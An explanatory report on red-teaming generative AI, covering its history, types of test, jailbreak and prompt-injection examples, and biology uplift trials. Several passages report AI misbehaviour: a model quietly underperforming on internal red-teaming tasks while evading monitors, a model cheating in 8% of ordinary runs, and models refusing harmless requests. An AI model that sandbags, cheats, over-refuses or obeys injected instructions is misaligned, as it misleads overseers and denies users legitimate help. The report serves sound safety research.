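# Red-teaming generative AI: types, goals and the publication of findings

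## What is red-teaming, and why is it applied to generative AI?

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system by trying to make it fail, misbehave or cause harm. Armies and computer-security teams have done it for decades. Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video, usually in answer to a written request. Their developers took up red-teaming on a large scale around 2022, and governments, universities and large groups of volunteers followed. Testers hope to find problems before the public does, such as a leaked password, a slur, a confidently stated falsehood or usable advice on building a weapon. These problems are very different, and the term now covers several kinds of test with different purposes.

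For example, in September and October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot in which members of the public attacked chatbots online. Any adult living in the United States could sign up, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). One of the three tasks involved a chatbot that answers questions about television series without giving away the plot. NIST instructed testers to "break" the chatbot's guardrails by getting it to reveal twists or endings (NIST, 2025). Testers could also succeed by getting it to withhold harmless information, such as which other shows the main actors had appeared in. The spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, so people could practise extracting a secret without handling a real one.

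The guardrails in this exercise are an example of a safeguard, which is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious use, and train models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so it is much more serious than one that extracts a single answer.

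NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, the briefing for the testers, asked them to note the specific conditions under which the chatbot failed and to look for patterns. Afterwards each tester reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and how much effort it took on a scale of one to five. They also reported whether it was obvious when the chatbot had broken a rule, whether they had changed strategy along the way, and whether anything harmful had turned up that was unrelated to television. The attack success rate, the most common statistic in this field, is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Separate assessors labelled the conversations, and NIST combined their labels with the testers' answers into a risk score out of ten. One spoiler chatbot scored 3.55. That score is hard to use on its own, and NIST warns against comparing it with the scores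 of applications that did other tasks. A developer would learn more from the notes on how the chatbot failed.

### From war games to language models

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier historians in tracing red-teaming to the thirteenth-century Catholic Church, whose "devil's advocate" argued against candidates for sainthood. The "red" comes from the Cold War, when the US military had some of its own people play the Soviet Union in war games against a blue team representing the US. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal use of "red team" to the 1960s.

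Computer security then borrowed the term for teams that break into an organisation's systems, with its permission, the way a real intruder would. Many of these testers came from the hacker scene, and *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes how hackers became respectable. In the 1980s the press and governments treated them as criminals. By the late 1990s some were publishing flaws on open mailing lists to shame companies into fixing them, and in 1998 the US Senate invited a hacker group called L0pht to testify. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty.

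Coordinated disclosure and safe harbour are two conventions from computer security that matter later in this report. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed delay, called the embargo. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith. Researchers want this promise because companies used to threaten hackers far more often than they rewarded them.

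Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, which soon began looking for offensive and false output as well as security holes. Within a few months in 2022, three laboratories published very different versions of the practice. Google DeepMind used one language model to write test prompts for another. OpenAI had outside experts examine its image generator DALL·E 2. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke its chatbot and let them judge what counted as harmful. In August 2023, over 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tested models from eight developers.

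That event led the public to think of red-teaming as typing clever prompts into a chatbot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected soon afterwards that this is closer to stress-testing than to what security red teams do. It leaves out, for example, attackers who steal a copy of the model or corrupt its training data.

### The 2023 definition

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Under this definition, the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often carry it out. Its examples of flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, unspecified "limitations" and risks of misuse. The order gave NIST 270 days to produce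 guidelines for such tests.

The words "often" and "most often" make the executive order's definition of red-teaming very loose. In cybersecurity, a red team is a group with authority to "emulate a potential adversary's attack", according to a definition quoted in The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*. The order's wording requires neither an adversary nor an attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that the wording arguably also covers penetration tests, bug bounties and automated scanning. It warned against treating these as interchangeable, since each has its own method.

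Feffer and colleagues listed the questions the definition left open: which risks red-teaming can be expected to catch, who should take part besides the developers and with what resources, how testers should document and report what they find, and whether red-teaming is enough on its own or what else is needed. They argued that without answers, a government can't build a rule on the term, and appeals to red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verge on security theater". Some security professionals also objected to the term's scope. One told Singh and colleagues that the security community gets "really salty" when people file fairness and transparency under red-teaming.

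President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The definition therefore lost its official standing before anyone had settled these questions. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes the testing of generative AI as fragmented and without standard methods. Sources also disagree on whether a machine can red-team. That review describes a setup in which one model attacks, a second judges and a third is the target, while NIST's glossary for its pilot confines red-teaming to human testers.

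### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

A penetration tester looks for ways into a given system, whereas a red team starts by considering what an adversary would do. If a bank hired both, the penetration tester would try to break the login page, while the red team would work out how a thief could get at the money, which might mean phoning the help desk and pretending to be a customer. According to Singh and colleagues, the difference is that a red team takes a wider view, covering an organisation's staff and procedures as well as its technology.

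To work this way, a team needs a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, with what skill and resources, and to what end. The adversary might be a bored teenager with a free account or a trained chemist with a laboratory, and a chatbot may be safe against the first but not the second. The team also needs to consider what the chemist could do with a search engine and a textbook. Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available. The spoiler exercise was hardly red-teaming in the old sense, because its instructions name a target and a rule to break but no adversary.

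A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It's easy to repeat, and every model faces the same questions. Red-teamers change their approach according to how the model responds. NIST's pilot included both, and neither consistently produced higher risk scores. A travel assistant scored 0.72 for risk on the fixed prompts and 2.88 with red-teamers, who found problems that the script had missed. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 3.39 with red-teamers. Its script had only eight prompts, but they combined a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a taste for raw meat in one hamburger recipe. These are sample scores from a single application each, and the two kinds of test used partly different questions, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence. Still, a well-chosen script can evidently reveal problems that improvising testers miss.

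The distinction between red-teaming and benchmarking is also becoming less clear. When a program sends thousands of machine-written attacks to a model and counts the successes, this is much like running a benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) attributes part of the confusion over the term "red-teaming" to such automated methods.

An audit checks a system against preset criteria and ends in a verdict. Feffer and colleagues cite an older security paper in which Wood and Duggan insist that red-teaming "is not an audit". The distinction matters because a red team depends on the people who built a system to tell it where the weak spots might be, and people tend to keep quiet when they think an auditor is grading them.

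### How a model's flaws differ from software bugs

The usual methods of testing software aren't enough for generative AI. A typical security bug is a specific mistake, such as failing to check what users type into a form or giving the wrong people access to a file. An engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and confirm that the bug is gone. A language model's failures can't be traced to a faulty line, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and even its makers often can't explain why a particular failure happened. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call these properties opacity and emergence. In practice, testers have to learn what a model does by provoking it, and they usually find a tendency to respond badly to a certain kind of request.

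A language model may not show a tendency every time it is tested. It assigns probabilities to possible next words and normally picks among them partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an exercise in which over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. One application withheld the data on one occasion and revealed it on another, after the identical prompt. Results could also differ between languages. One participant needed 58 techniques and just over an hour to get the data out in English, but got it from the same application with a single plain question in Khmer. That is one person's experience, but it shows that a single refusal in English is weak evidence that the data is secure.

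Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. This was easy with spoilers because NIST had written the rule, but it's much harder with bias, politics or sex. Gillespie and colleagues observe that the big AI companies rarely explain how they decide what is harmful, or whether their teams are the right people to judge. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of the Nazi era as a multiracial group. This happened because Google had been adding hidden terms for diversity to users' requests so that, for example, a picture of chief executives wouldn't contain only white men. Some critics called the results ahistorical or "woke", while others held that a model shouldn't reproduce the biases of the past. A test might have caught the images, but it couldn't have settled that argument.

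Repairs to models often work only in part. In a small example, five staff members at the research organisation NORC put 28 prompts to a chatbot for people who care for older relatives. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) reports that the chatbot repeated users' names back to them after they had disclosed a crisis. NORC added a filter for personal information, which is close to an ordinary software fix. The testers also found that the chatbot adapted its advice too little to people's cultures and circumstances. NORC turned to training on a broader body of data, which may well help, but there is no obvious point at which this problem would be solved.

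Some flaws in AI systems still have no known fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, and Sinha and colleagues report little progress in preventing this. They add that conventional computing also has flaws that cannot be fixed, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add defences around the weak part.

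Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming should be a branch of cyber red-teaming. In the literature they examined, no paper on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component, and no paper on AI red teams described the preparatory stages that security teams treat as routine, so the two communities have much to learn from each other. Opponents think AI is different enough to need its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, but the counterargument is that attackers will target any part of a system, whether or not it uses AI.

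Prompt injection supports that reply. In this kind of attack, instructions hidden in material a model reads turn the model against its user. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, uses the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. An attacker could send that user an email containing instructions for the assistant. The damage depends on whether the model obeys and equally on the ordinary software around it, which controls what the assistant can open and send. But the argument is weaker where there is no attacker, as when a chatbot gives bad advice to someone who asked an innocent question. Security practice has little to offer there. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues.

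Whether anyone can fix a flaw depends on who holds the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it or add a filter, and every user gets the change. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker can't recall or patch the copies already in circulation. Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can repair the flaw during the embargo, but the maker of an open-weight model can repair only future versions. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer embargoes for such cases and coordination among more parties, including those who have built products on the model.

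## What kinds of red-teaming are there, and what is each for?

There is no official list of red-teaming types. In its *Response to NIST RFI* (2024), the think tank IAPS asked NIST to define and distinguish them. Work on an international specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, began in April 2025, and its scope includes definitions. Practitioners also disagree about what red-teaming is. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' models described the job as simulating an adversary to find technical risks. Other interviewees stressed catching harmful content before users see it, and one compared red teams to security guards.

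Sorting the tests by the question each can answer is useful because the question determines who should do the testing, what they need access to and what the result can be used for. The table below lists six questions and names the kind of test that answers each.

| Kind of test | Threat model | Access needed | Measure of success | Who uses the result | What finding nothing would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
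| Capability test: what dangerous things can the model do? | Someone who wants to do serious harm and needs help | The model with its safeguards off | Uplift, or dangerous tasks completed | The developer, deciding how strong the safeguards must be; governments | The model can't do it, or the testers failed to draw it out |
| Safeguard test: do the safeguards hold? | Someone determined to get forbidden help | The model with its safeguards on | Attack success rate, or the cost of a working jailbreak | The team that builds the safeguards | These attackers failed with this much effort |
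| Exploratory test: what unforeseen harms appear in ordinary or hostile use? | Left open: any user, well-meaning or not | A version close to what the public will get | New kinds of problem, and how serious they are | Product and policy teams | Little, since nobody knows how much there was to find |
| Product test: can the whole product be attacked? | An intruder after data or control | The product with its tools, data and permissions | Whether the attacker reached a set goal, such as a customer file | Security engineers; companies that buy the product | The routes the team tried are closed in that set-up |
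| Conduct test: does the model itself misbehave? | The model, with no human attacker | The model at work on realistic tasks, with a record of its actions | Share of runs in which it cheats, deceives or oversteps | The developer, before giving the model more freedom | It behaves well, or behaves well in tests like these |
| Participatory test: what do affected people regard as harm? | Set by the participants | The ordinary interface, and a say in what counts as failure | Harms that participants name, and where they disagree | Whoever writes the rules for the model's behaviour | These people had no objection, though others might |

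The threat model matters most, because the rest of the row depends on it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* formally defines a threat model for jailbreaking in three parts: a rule for deciding whether a response to a request counts as a failure, a distribution over the harmful requests an attacker might make, and a set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds given all three. If any of them changes, the result estimates a different probability, even if it is still called an "attack success rate".

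### Tests that people confuse

A capability test and a safeguard test can give opposite results on the same model. A model may contain a great deal of information about nerve agents despite excellent filters, or nothing dangerous even without filters. If a jailbreak produces a recipe that wouldn't work, someone testing the safeguards would probably score it as a success for the attacker, while a chemist testing capabilities would score it as a failure.

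The two tests also need different versions of the model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists what each version is good for. An early version without safeguards gives the developer an idea of the underlying risk, but it is harder to use, may not show everything the finished model can do, and may be out of date by release. Testers can try the safeguards on later versions. Only the released product has all the safeguards, including the monitoring that catches and bans abusive users, but by then the public can already use it.

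The usual measure for safeguards is the attack success rate, but the cost of an attack may be more informative. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In the first round, in July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Such a price is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how much damage the attacker could do with the answers, which requires a capability test.

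Exploratory tests, unlike both of these, have no fixed target. Outside testers of the speech features in OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. A test with a list of forbidden outputs would have caught this only if someone had thought to include it. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* includes harm from "benign or expected inputs" in its account of red-teaming, alongside malicious use. Kennedy and colleagues describe the main aim of existing practice as coverage, or a view of a system's entire "harm surface". That aim is reasonable, but a team can't calculate what share of an unknown surface it has covered, so it can only report what it found and where it looked.

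Product tests and conduct tests are easy to confuse because both often involve an assistant with access to email, files or other software. CSET illustrates the difference with a company's assistant. Testing whether prompt injection can extract confidential data from the assistant helps assess the risk from attackers, but it doesn't fully represent the risk that the assistant destroys the company's digital infrastructure on its own while working for well-meaning staff. CSET's researcher examined 23 tools for red-teaming and related evaluation and concluded that each tool's design builds in a threat model. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, centres on prompt injection. A company that uses such a tool therefore adopts its threat model, even if nobody there has considered it.

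Sinha and colleagues insist that red teams testing a product attack the whole system. They say AI red teams often fail by looking only at the model, overlooking an easier path to the same end, or speculating about threats without checking what real attackers do. For example, a model's refusal to hand over a customer file matters less if an attacker can get the file with a stolen password.

A conduct test treats the model itself as the adversary. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the specialist testing company Gray Swan, reports conduct separately from safeguards. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, the safeguards result was a 5.7% chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The conduct result was that the model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, and averaging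 them would be meaningless.

Different kinds of red-teaming also inform different decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, puts alignment testing before the company's own staff use a model, and protection against misuse at scale before the public uses it. The public can't misuse a model that nobody outside the company can reach, but the model could still do damage on the company's own computers.

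A clean result from a capability or conduct test can also mislead because the model may not have been trying. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

In a participatory test, the people affected by a model help decide what rule it should follow. These tests are the hardest kind to recognise, because other kinds can also use public testers. NIST's spoiler exercise did, but it was a safeguard test because NIST set the rule the testers were to break. Singh and colleagues argue for involving affected people in these decisions, partly because the companies that build models have more power than the people who live with the results.

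Companies also have a practical use for it. Ahmad and colleagues report that after a round of testing, OpenAI staff check whether each worrying example falls under an existing policy and, if so, whether it breaks that policy. If no policy applies, they have to decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. A safeguard test can't help with that decision because it starts from an existing policy.

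### How much exercises differ in practice

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed what people were doing under the name of red-teaming. They compared six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event. They also surveyed 104 research papers, found mainly by searching for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak", and compared their conclusions with public comments sent to NIST. Their information about the six exercises came from published reports and news stories, and companies don't disclose everything they do. The review is therefore good evidence of how varied the published work was, but weaker evidence of what companies did privately.

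The exercises differed in their purpose, threat model (if any), testers, resources and methods, as well as in what was tested and what happened afterwards. Anthropic investigated risks to national security in one exercise, while other teams looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Broad aims were more common. Developers hoped that vague instructions would lead testers to explore many kinds of harm, but some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind because it was easy to produce.

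Time, model access and the attackers' assumed abilities varied just as much. Crowdworkers and volunteers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Experts sometimes got a version of the model without safeguards, but crowdworkers and volunteers used the models only through an ordinary API. The attackers imagined in the research papers ranged from someone who can only type prompts to someone who can corrupt the training data.

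The methods in the papers fell into four groups. In 20 papers, people wrote and judged the attacks by hand, and in 42 they did so with help from AI. Another 14 used a program that keeps altering a prompt until an attack works, and 28 targeted a specific weakness, such as a model's poor grasp of less common languages.

Each of the six exercises turned up harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers may have fixed the worst problems first, but outsiders often couldn't check because companies gave few details of their fixes once a model was public. Only half of the exercises came with published examples of the harmful behaviour. One of those, unusually, released all 38,961 of its attacks.

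### Risks people agree on and risks they dispute

Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by whether people would agree that the output is harmful. They call a risk "consentive" if people agree on its definition and how dangerous it is, so that a properly working model should not produce it in any context. Their examples include revealing private information, leaking training data, and writing phishing messages or insecure code. A risk is "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition or seriousness. Hate speech is a clear example because it has many definitions. Pictures of blood are another, since they may be acceptable in some settings but not others.

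Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt with disputed risks (outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts), 19 with agreed ones (outputs that never are) and 14 with both. The remaining 2 started from neither, on the view that testers should first work out what counts as a problem. Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers have put too much effort into disputed risks at the expense of agreed ones. They add that suppressing disputed outputs has a downside, and cite a model that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

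The distinction is useful but hard to maintain, and they acknowledge that the two types are ends of a spectrum. They put bomb-making instructions on the disputed side, partly because related information is on Wikipedia, and phishing messages on the agreed side. Yet a company that trains its staff to spot phishing needs examples of phishing. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, point out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. They recommend scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model returned, and counting refusals of legitimate requests as failures. On that view, very few outputs are wrong in every context, though leaking a stranger's medical records surely comes close.

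The number of papers is only a rough guide to effort, since one paper may take a weekend and another a year. Disputed harms may deserve a lot of attention if users meet them often, but testing for them takes an extra step. Testers can start counting leaked passwords straight away, whereas for hate speech someone first has to settle on a definition and defend it, or the attack success rate will mostly reflect the definition. Participatory tests can supply that step.

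### Questions to ask before, during and after

Feffer and colleagues turned their findings into a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. Before it starts, a team should be able to say:

- which version of the model it is testing, at what stage of development and with which safeguards already in place
- whether it wants to illustrate a few flaws, find a broad range of them, or measure the risk of one in particular
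- why it chose that flaw over others, and how much risk would be acceptable
- what would count as a successful exercise, and whether someone else could repeat it.

During the exercise, the team should record how it chose the testers, how many come from outside the company, what expertise they have, what blind spots they may share and what they stand to gain or lose. It should also record their instructions, their access to the model, any automated tools, and their limits on time and computing power. Teams can easily forget to ask whether these resources realistically match those of the adversary. Half an hour with a chatbot is enough to simulate a teenager's casual misuse reasonably well, but not an attack by an intelligence agency.

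Afterwards, the team should state what it found, who may read the report and when, and why it is withholding any details. It should also report how much time, money, computing and expertise the exercise took, and whether it met the criteria set at the start. Each proposed repair should have someone responsible for making it and a way to check that it worked.

The list is a starting point, and Feffer and colleagues left evaluating it to future work. Still, it makes sense to put the question about acceptable risk first, because a company that learns of a flaw a week before launch has an incentive to decide it is acceptable.

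### Other ways to divide the field

Many published classifications sort red-teaming by who does the testing. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI distinguishes testing by the general public, by experts, by a combination of the two, and by people working together with AI. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) divides red-teaming into expert, public and automated. These divisions help with planning and budgets, but they don't establish what a result means, since the same experts could run both capability tests and safeguard tests.

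Ahmad and colleagues come closer to sorting red-teaming by the question it is meant to answer. They say outside testers can discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, add specialist knowledge and provide an independent assessment. The first two goals correspond to exploratory and safeguard tests. Specialist knowledge and independence are reasons to choose particular people, and would be useful in any of the six kinds of red-teaming.

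Researchers also disagree about whether red-teaming includes the study of ordinary use. Schwartz and colleagues assign that mainly to field testing, in which people use a system over several sessions, perhaps for days or weeks, while researchers observe how they adapt to it and what they do with its answers. NIST also kept red-teaming and field testing separate in its pilot. Under this division, the hostile part of an exploratory test counts as red-teaming, and the part that studies ordinary use counts mainly as field testing. There is a good case for separating them, because attempts to break a chatbot are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will have problems. After red-teamers find a failure, a field test can show whether it happens in normal use.

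In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) distinguish "micro-level" red-teaming of the model from "macro-level" red-teaming of the system at every stage, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the first stage, when there is nothing to attack yet, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, who might be hurt and what the system must never do. They think the many AI companies that test a finished product are missing the original point of red-teaming, which was to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out.

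None of the six kinds in the table covers that early work, because they all test something that already exists. Majumdar and colleagues are right that early work can prevent mistakes that no later test could undo. But the term "red-teaming" already covers too many activities, and a review of whether to build a product is probably easier to discuss under another name.

### When the test and the conclusion don't match

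Suppose a company makes a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about housing law. Before launch, the company hires a firm to jailbreak it. The testers work from a list of forbidden requests, such as help with forging a lease or threatening a landlord. They make 2,000 attempts and succeed in 12, an attack success rate of 0.6%. The company announces that expert red-teaming has shown that the chatbot is safe for tenants.

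The safeguard test the company ordered shows only that these testers, using these methods, rarely got forbidden help. The company could also repeat it to check a later version, as long as the attacks and the scoring stayed the same. The test provides almost no evidence about how well the system serves tenants, because none of the 2,000 attempts was an honest question about housing law. A tenant who asks how long she has to contest an eviction, and gets the wrong date, could lose her home even though nobody attacked the system.

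One of CSET's example threat models is similar: ordinary users, who may have no legal background, get false legal advice that can lead to consequences such as fines and court sanctions. NIST's 2024 guidance likewise warns that jailbreaking tests may not systematically assess whether a system is valid or reliable.

The mistake is easy to make because jailbreaking studies usually equate safety with refusing requests, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticises. By that standard, a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that guards against this by also measuring whether models answer harmless requests. That is an improvement, but it wouldn't support the company's claim, since a chatbot can answer a harmless question and get the law wrong.

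To support its claim, the company needed an exploratory test in which tenants asked their own questions and housing lawyers checked the answers. It could have noticed this before spending any money by asking the question that Ahmad and colleagues suggest for starting each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Here the main risk is that the chatbot itself gives tenants wrong advice. The jailbreak test would still have been worth buying, but only to find out about the forged leases and the threats.

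## Can the model do serious harm, and do its safeguards hold?

A developer who worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon needs to test the model's capabilities and its safeguards separately, because combining the tests makes both results unreliable. If a model refuses a question about viruses, testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. They often score the refusal as a mistake, which can make the model seem less capable than it is. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model, answered 37.9% of a set of advanced biology questions correctly, or 39.8% leaving out the ones it refused. The gap would be much larger for a model that refused more often. For its tests on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a "helpful-only" version of Claude Mythos 5, from which it had removed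 the safeguards. Even this version sometimes considered refusing or underperformed, though Anthropic thinks this made little difference to the results.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better protected. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models' scores on capability benchmarks explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks.

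### Combining the two results

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can help with serious harm** | Low risk for as long as the safeguards last and nobody steals the model | High risk: whoever finds a jailbreak gets the help |
| **The model can't** | Low risk, and the safeguards mostly inconvenience honest users | Low risk for now, but a bad sign for the developer's next model |

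Multiplying the two results gives an estimate of the risk the model adds. Suppose that 100 people try to use a model for an attack, five of them get past the safeguards, and the model raises each one's chance of success by two percentage points. The model then adds 0.1 expected successful attacks. Halving either the number who get through or the help they receive would halve that figure. The estimate is probably too low, because people who are good at jailbreaking may also be better than average at using what they get.

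Real models are hard to place in the table. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is whether a model significantly helps people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use them. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5 had crossed that threshold, so it treated the model as capable and protected it with filters, a bug bounty and security against theft. The public gets the same underlying model, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the version without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's parameters. The same model can therefore be in the top left of the table for a lone novice and in the top right for a government.

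When a capability test is inconclusive, it is sensible to assume that the model has the dangerous capability, but this makes the safeguards more important. Anthropic acknowledges that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has protections in place. If those protections fail, the developer may have only a vague idea of how much damage to expect.

Reflection AI had to rely on the capability result. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests in one benchmark, so it answered about a third of them without any jailbreak. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to refuse less. The company nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer uses it, the accepted level of risk can rise over time, because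 each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still get the same rating.

For some crimes, models differ too little in capability for it to matter much. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models on fraud and cybercrime, newer and larger ones did not consistently give more harmful help. "Uncensored" open-weight versions gave substantially more than models with safeguards.

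### How an uplift study works

In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published an early study of whether language models would help people plan a biological attack. Teams of three played the attackers, and each person had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts judged the viability of the plans, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between those made with and without AI. The result was reassuring about the models of 2023, but the study involved few teams and compared only written plans.

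*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in a real laboratory in summer 2025. The threat model was a novice working alone who wants to build a virus from its known genetic sequence. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

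All participants received four hours of training in how to use AI, and an independent statistician then randomly split them into two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet, but firewalls blocked AI tools. This group was the baseline for measuring uplift. The other 77 people had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters.

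The organisers couldn't ethically ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so they chose harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that makes cells glow green. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions.

Staff graded the participants' samples using laboratory instruments, without knowing which group each sample came from. The organisers had registered the main outcome in advance as completing all three core tasks, so they couldn't pick the most striking comparison afterwards. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%).

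This is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The organisers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems likely, and a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

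Stand-in tasks could bias the result in either direction. The laboratory provided equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But a real attacker might practise for much longer than eight weeks or use AI more skilfully, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded any pictures for a model to examine. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, but thinks the result was informative because it surprised most experts. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would finish.

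Such trials are slow and expensive. This one cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR article proposes running one about every six months to check the quicker benchmarks used in between. That could work where a company can still tighten safeguards after a worrying result, but not for an open-weight release.

### Why desk-based trials give different answers

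Another study of mid-2025 models found much greater uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison.

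The study was less controlled than Active Site's. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with a technical background each worked under one condition. However, the results probably differed mainly because the tasks were different. A language model can answer questions about laboratory procedures by itself, and the models working alone often outscored the novices using them. A novice can copy a model's correct answer, but still needs physical skill to keep cells alive. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also takes the two studies as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

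Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed. They were paid volunteers describing their own experience, and the questions came from benchmarks, so this doesn't show that a determined attacker could get a weapon recipe. But it suggests that the safeguards of 2025 seldom hindered long sessions on risky biology.

Reflection AI's trial, from November 2026, is more recent and much smaller. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already done. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Experts in influenza and in security had listed and weighted 14 items that a workable plan must contain. They left out several important items so that the scoring guide wouldn't be dangerous. One expert then scored each plan. Eighty percent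 of the score depended on which items the plan contained, and the rest on how far it got through the necessary sequence of stages.

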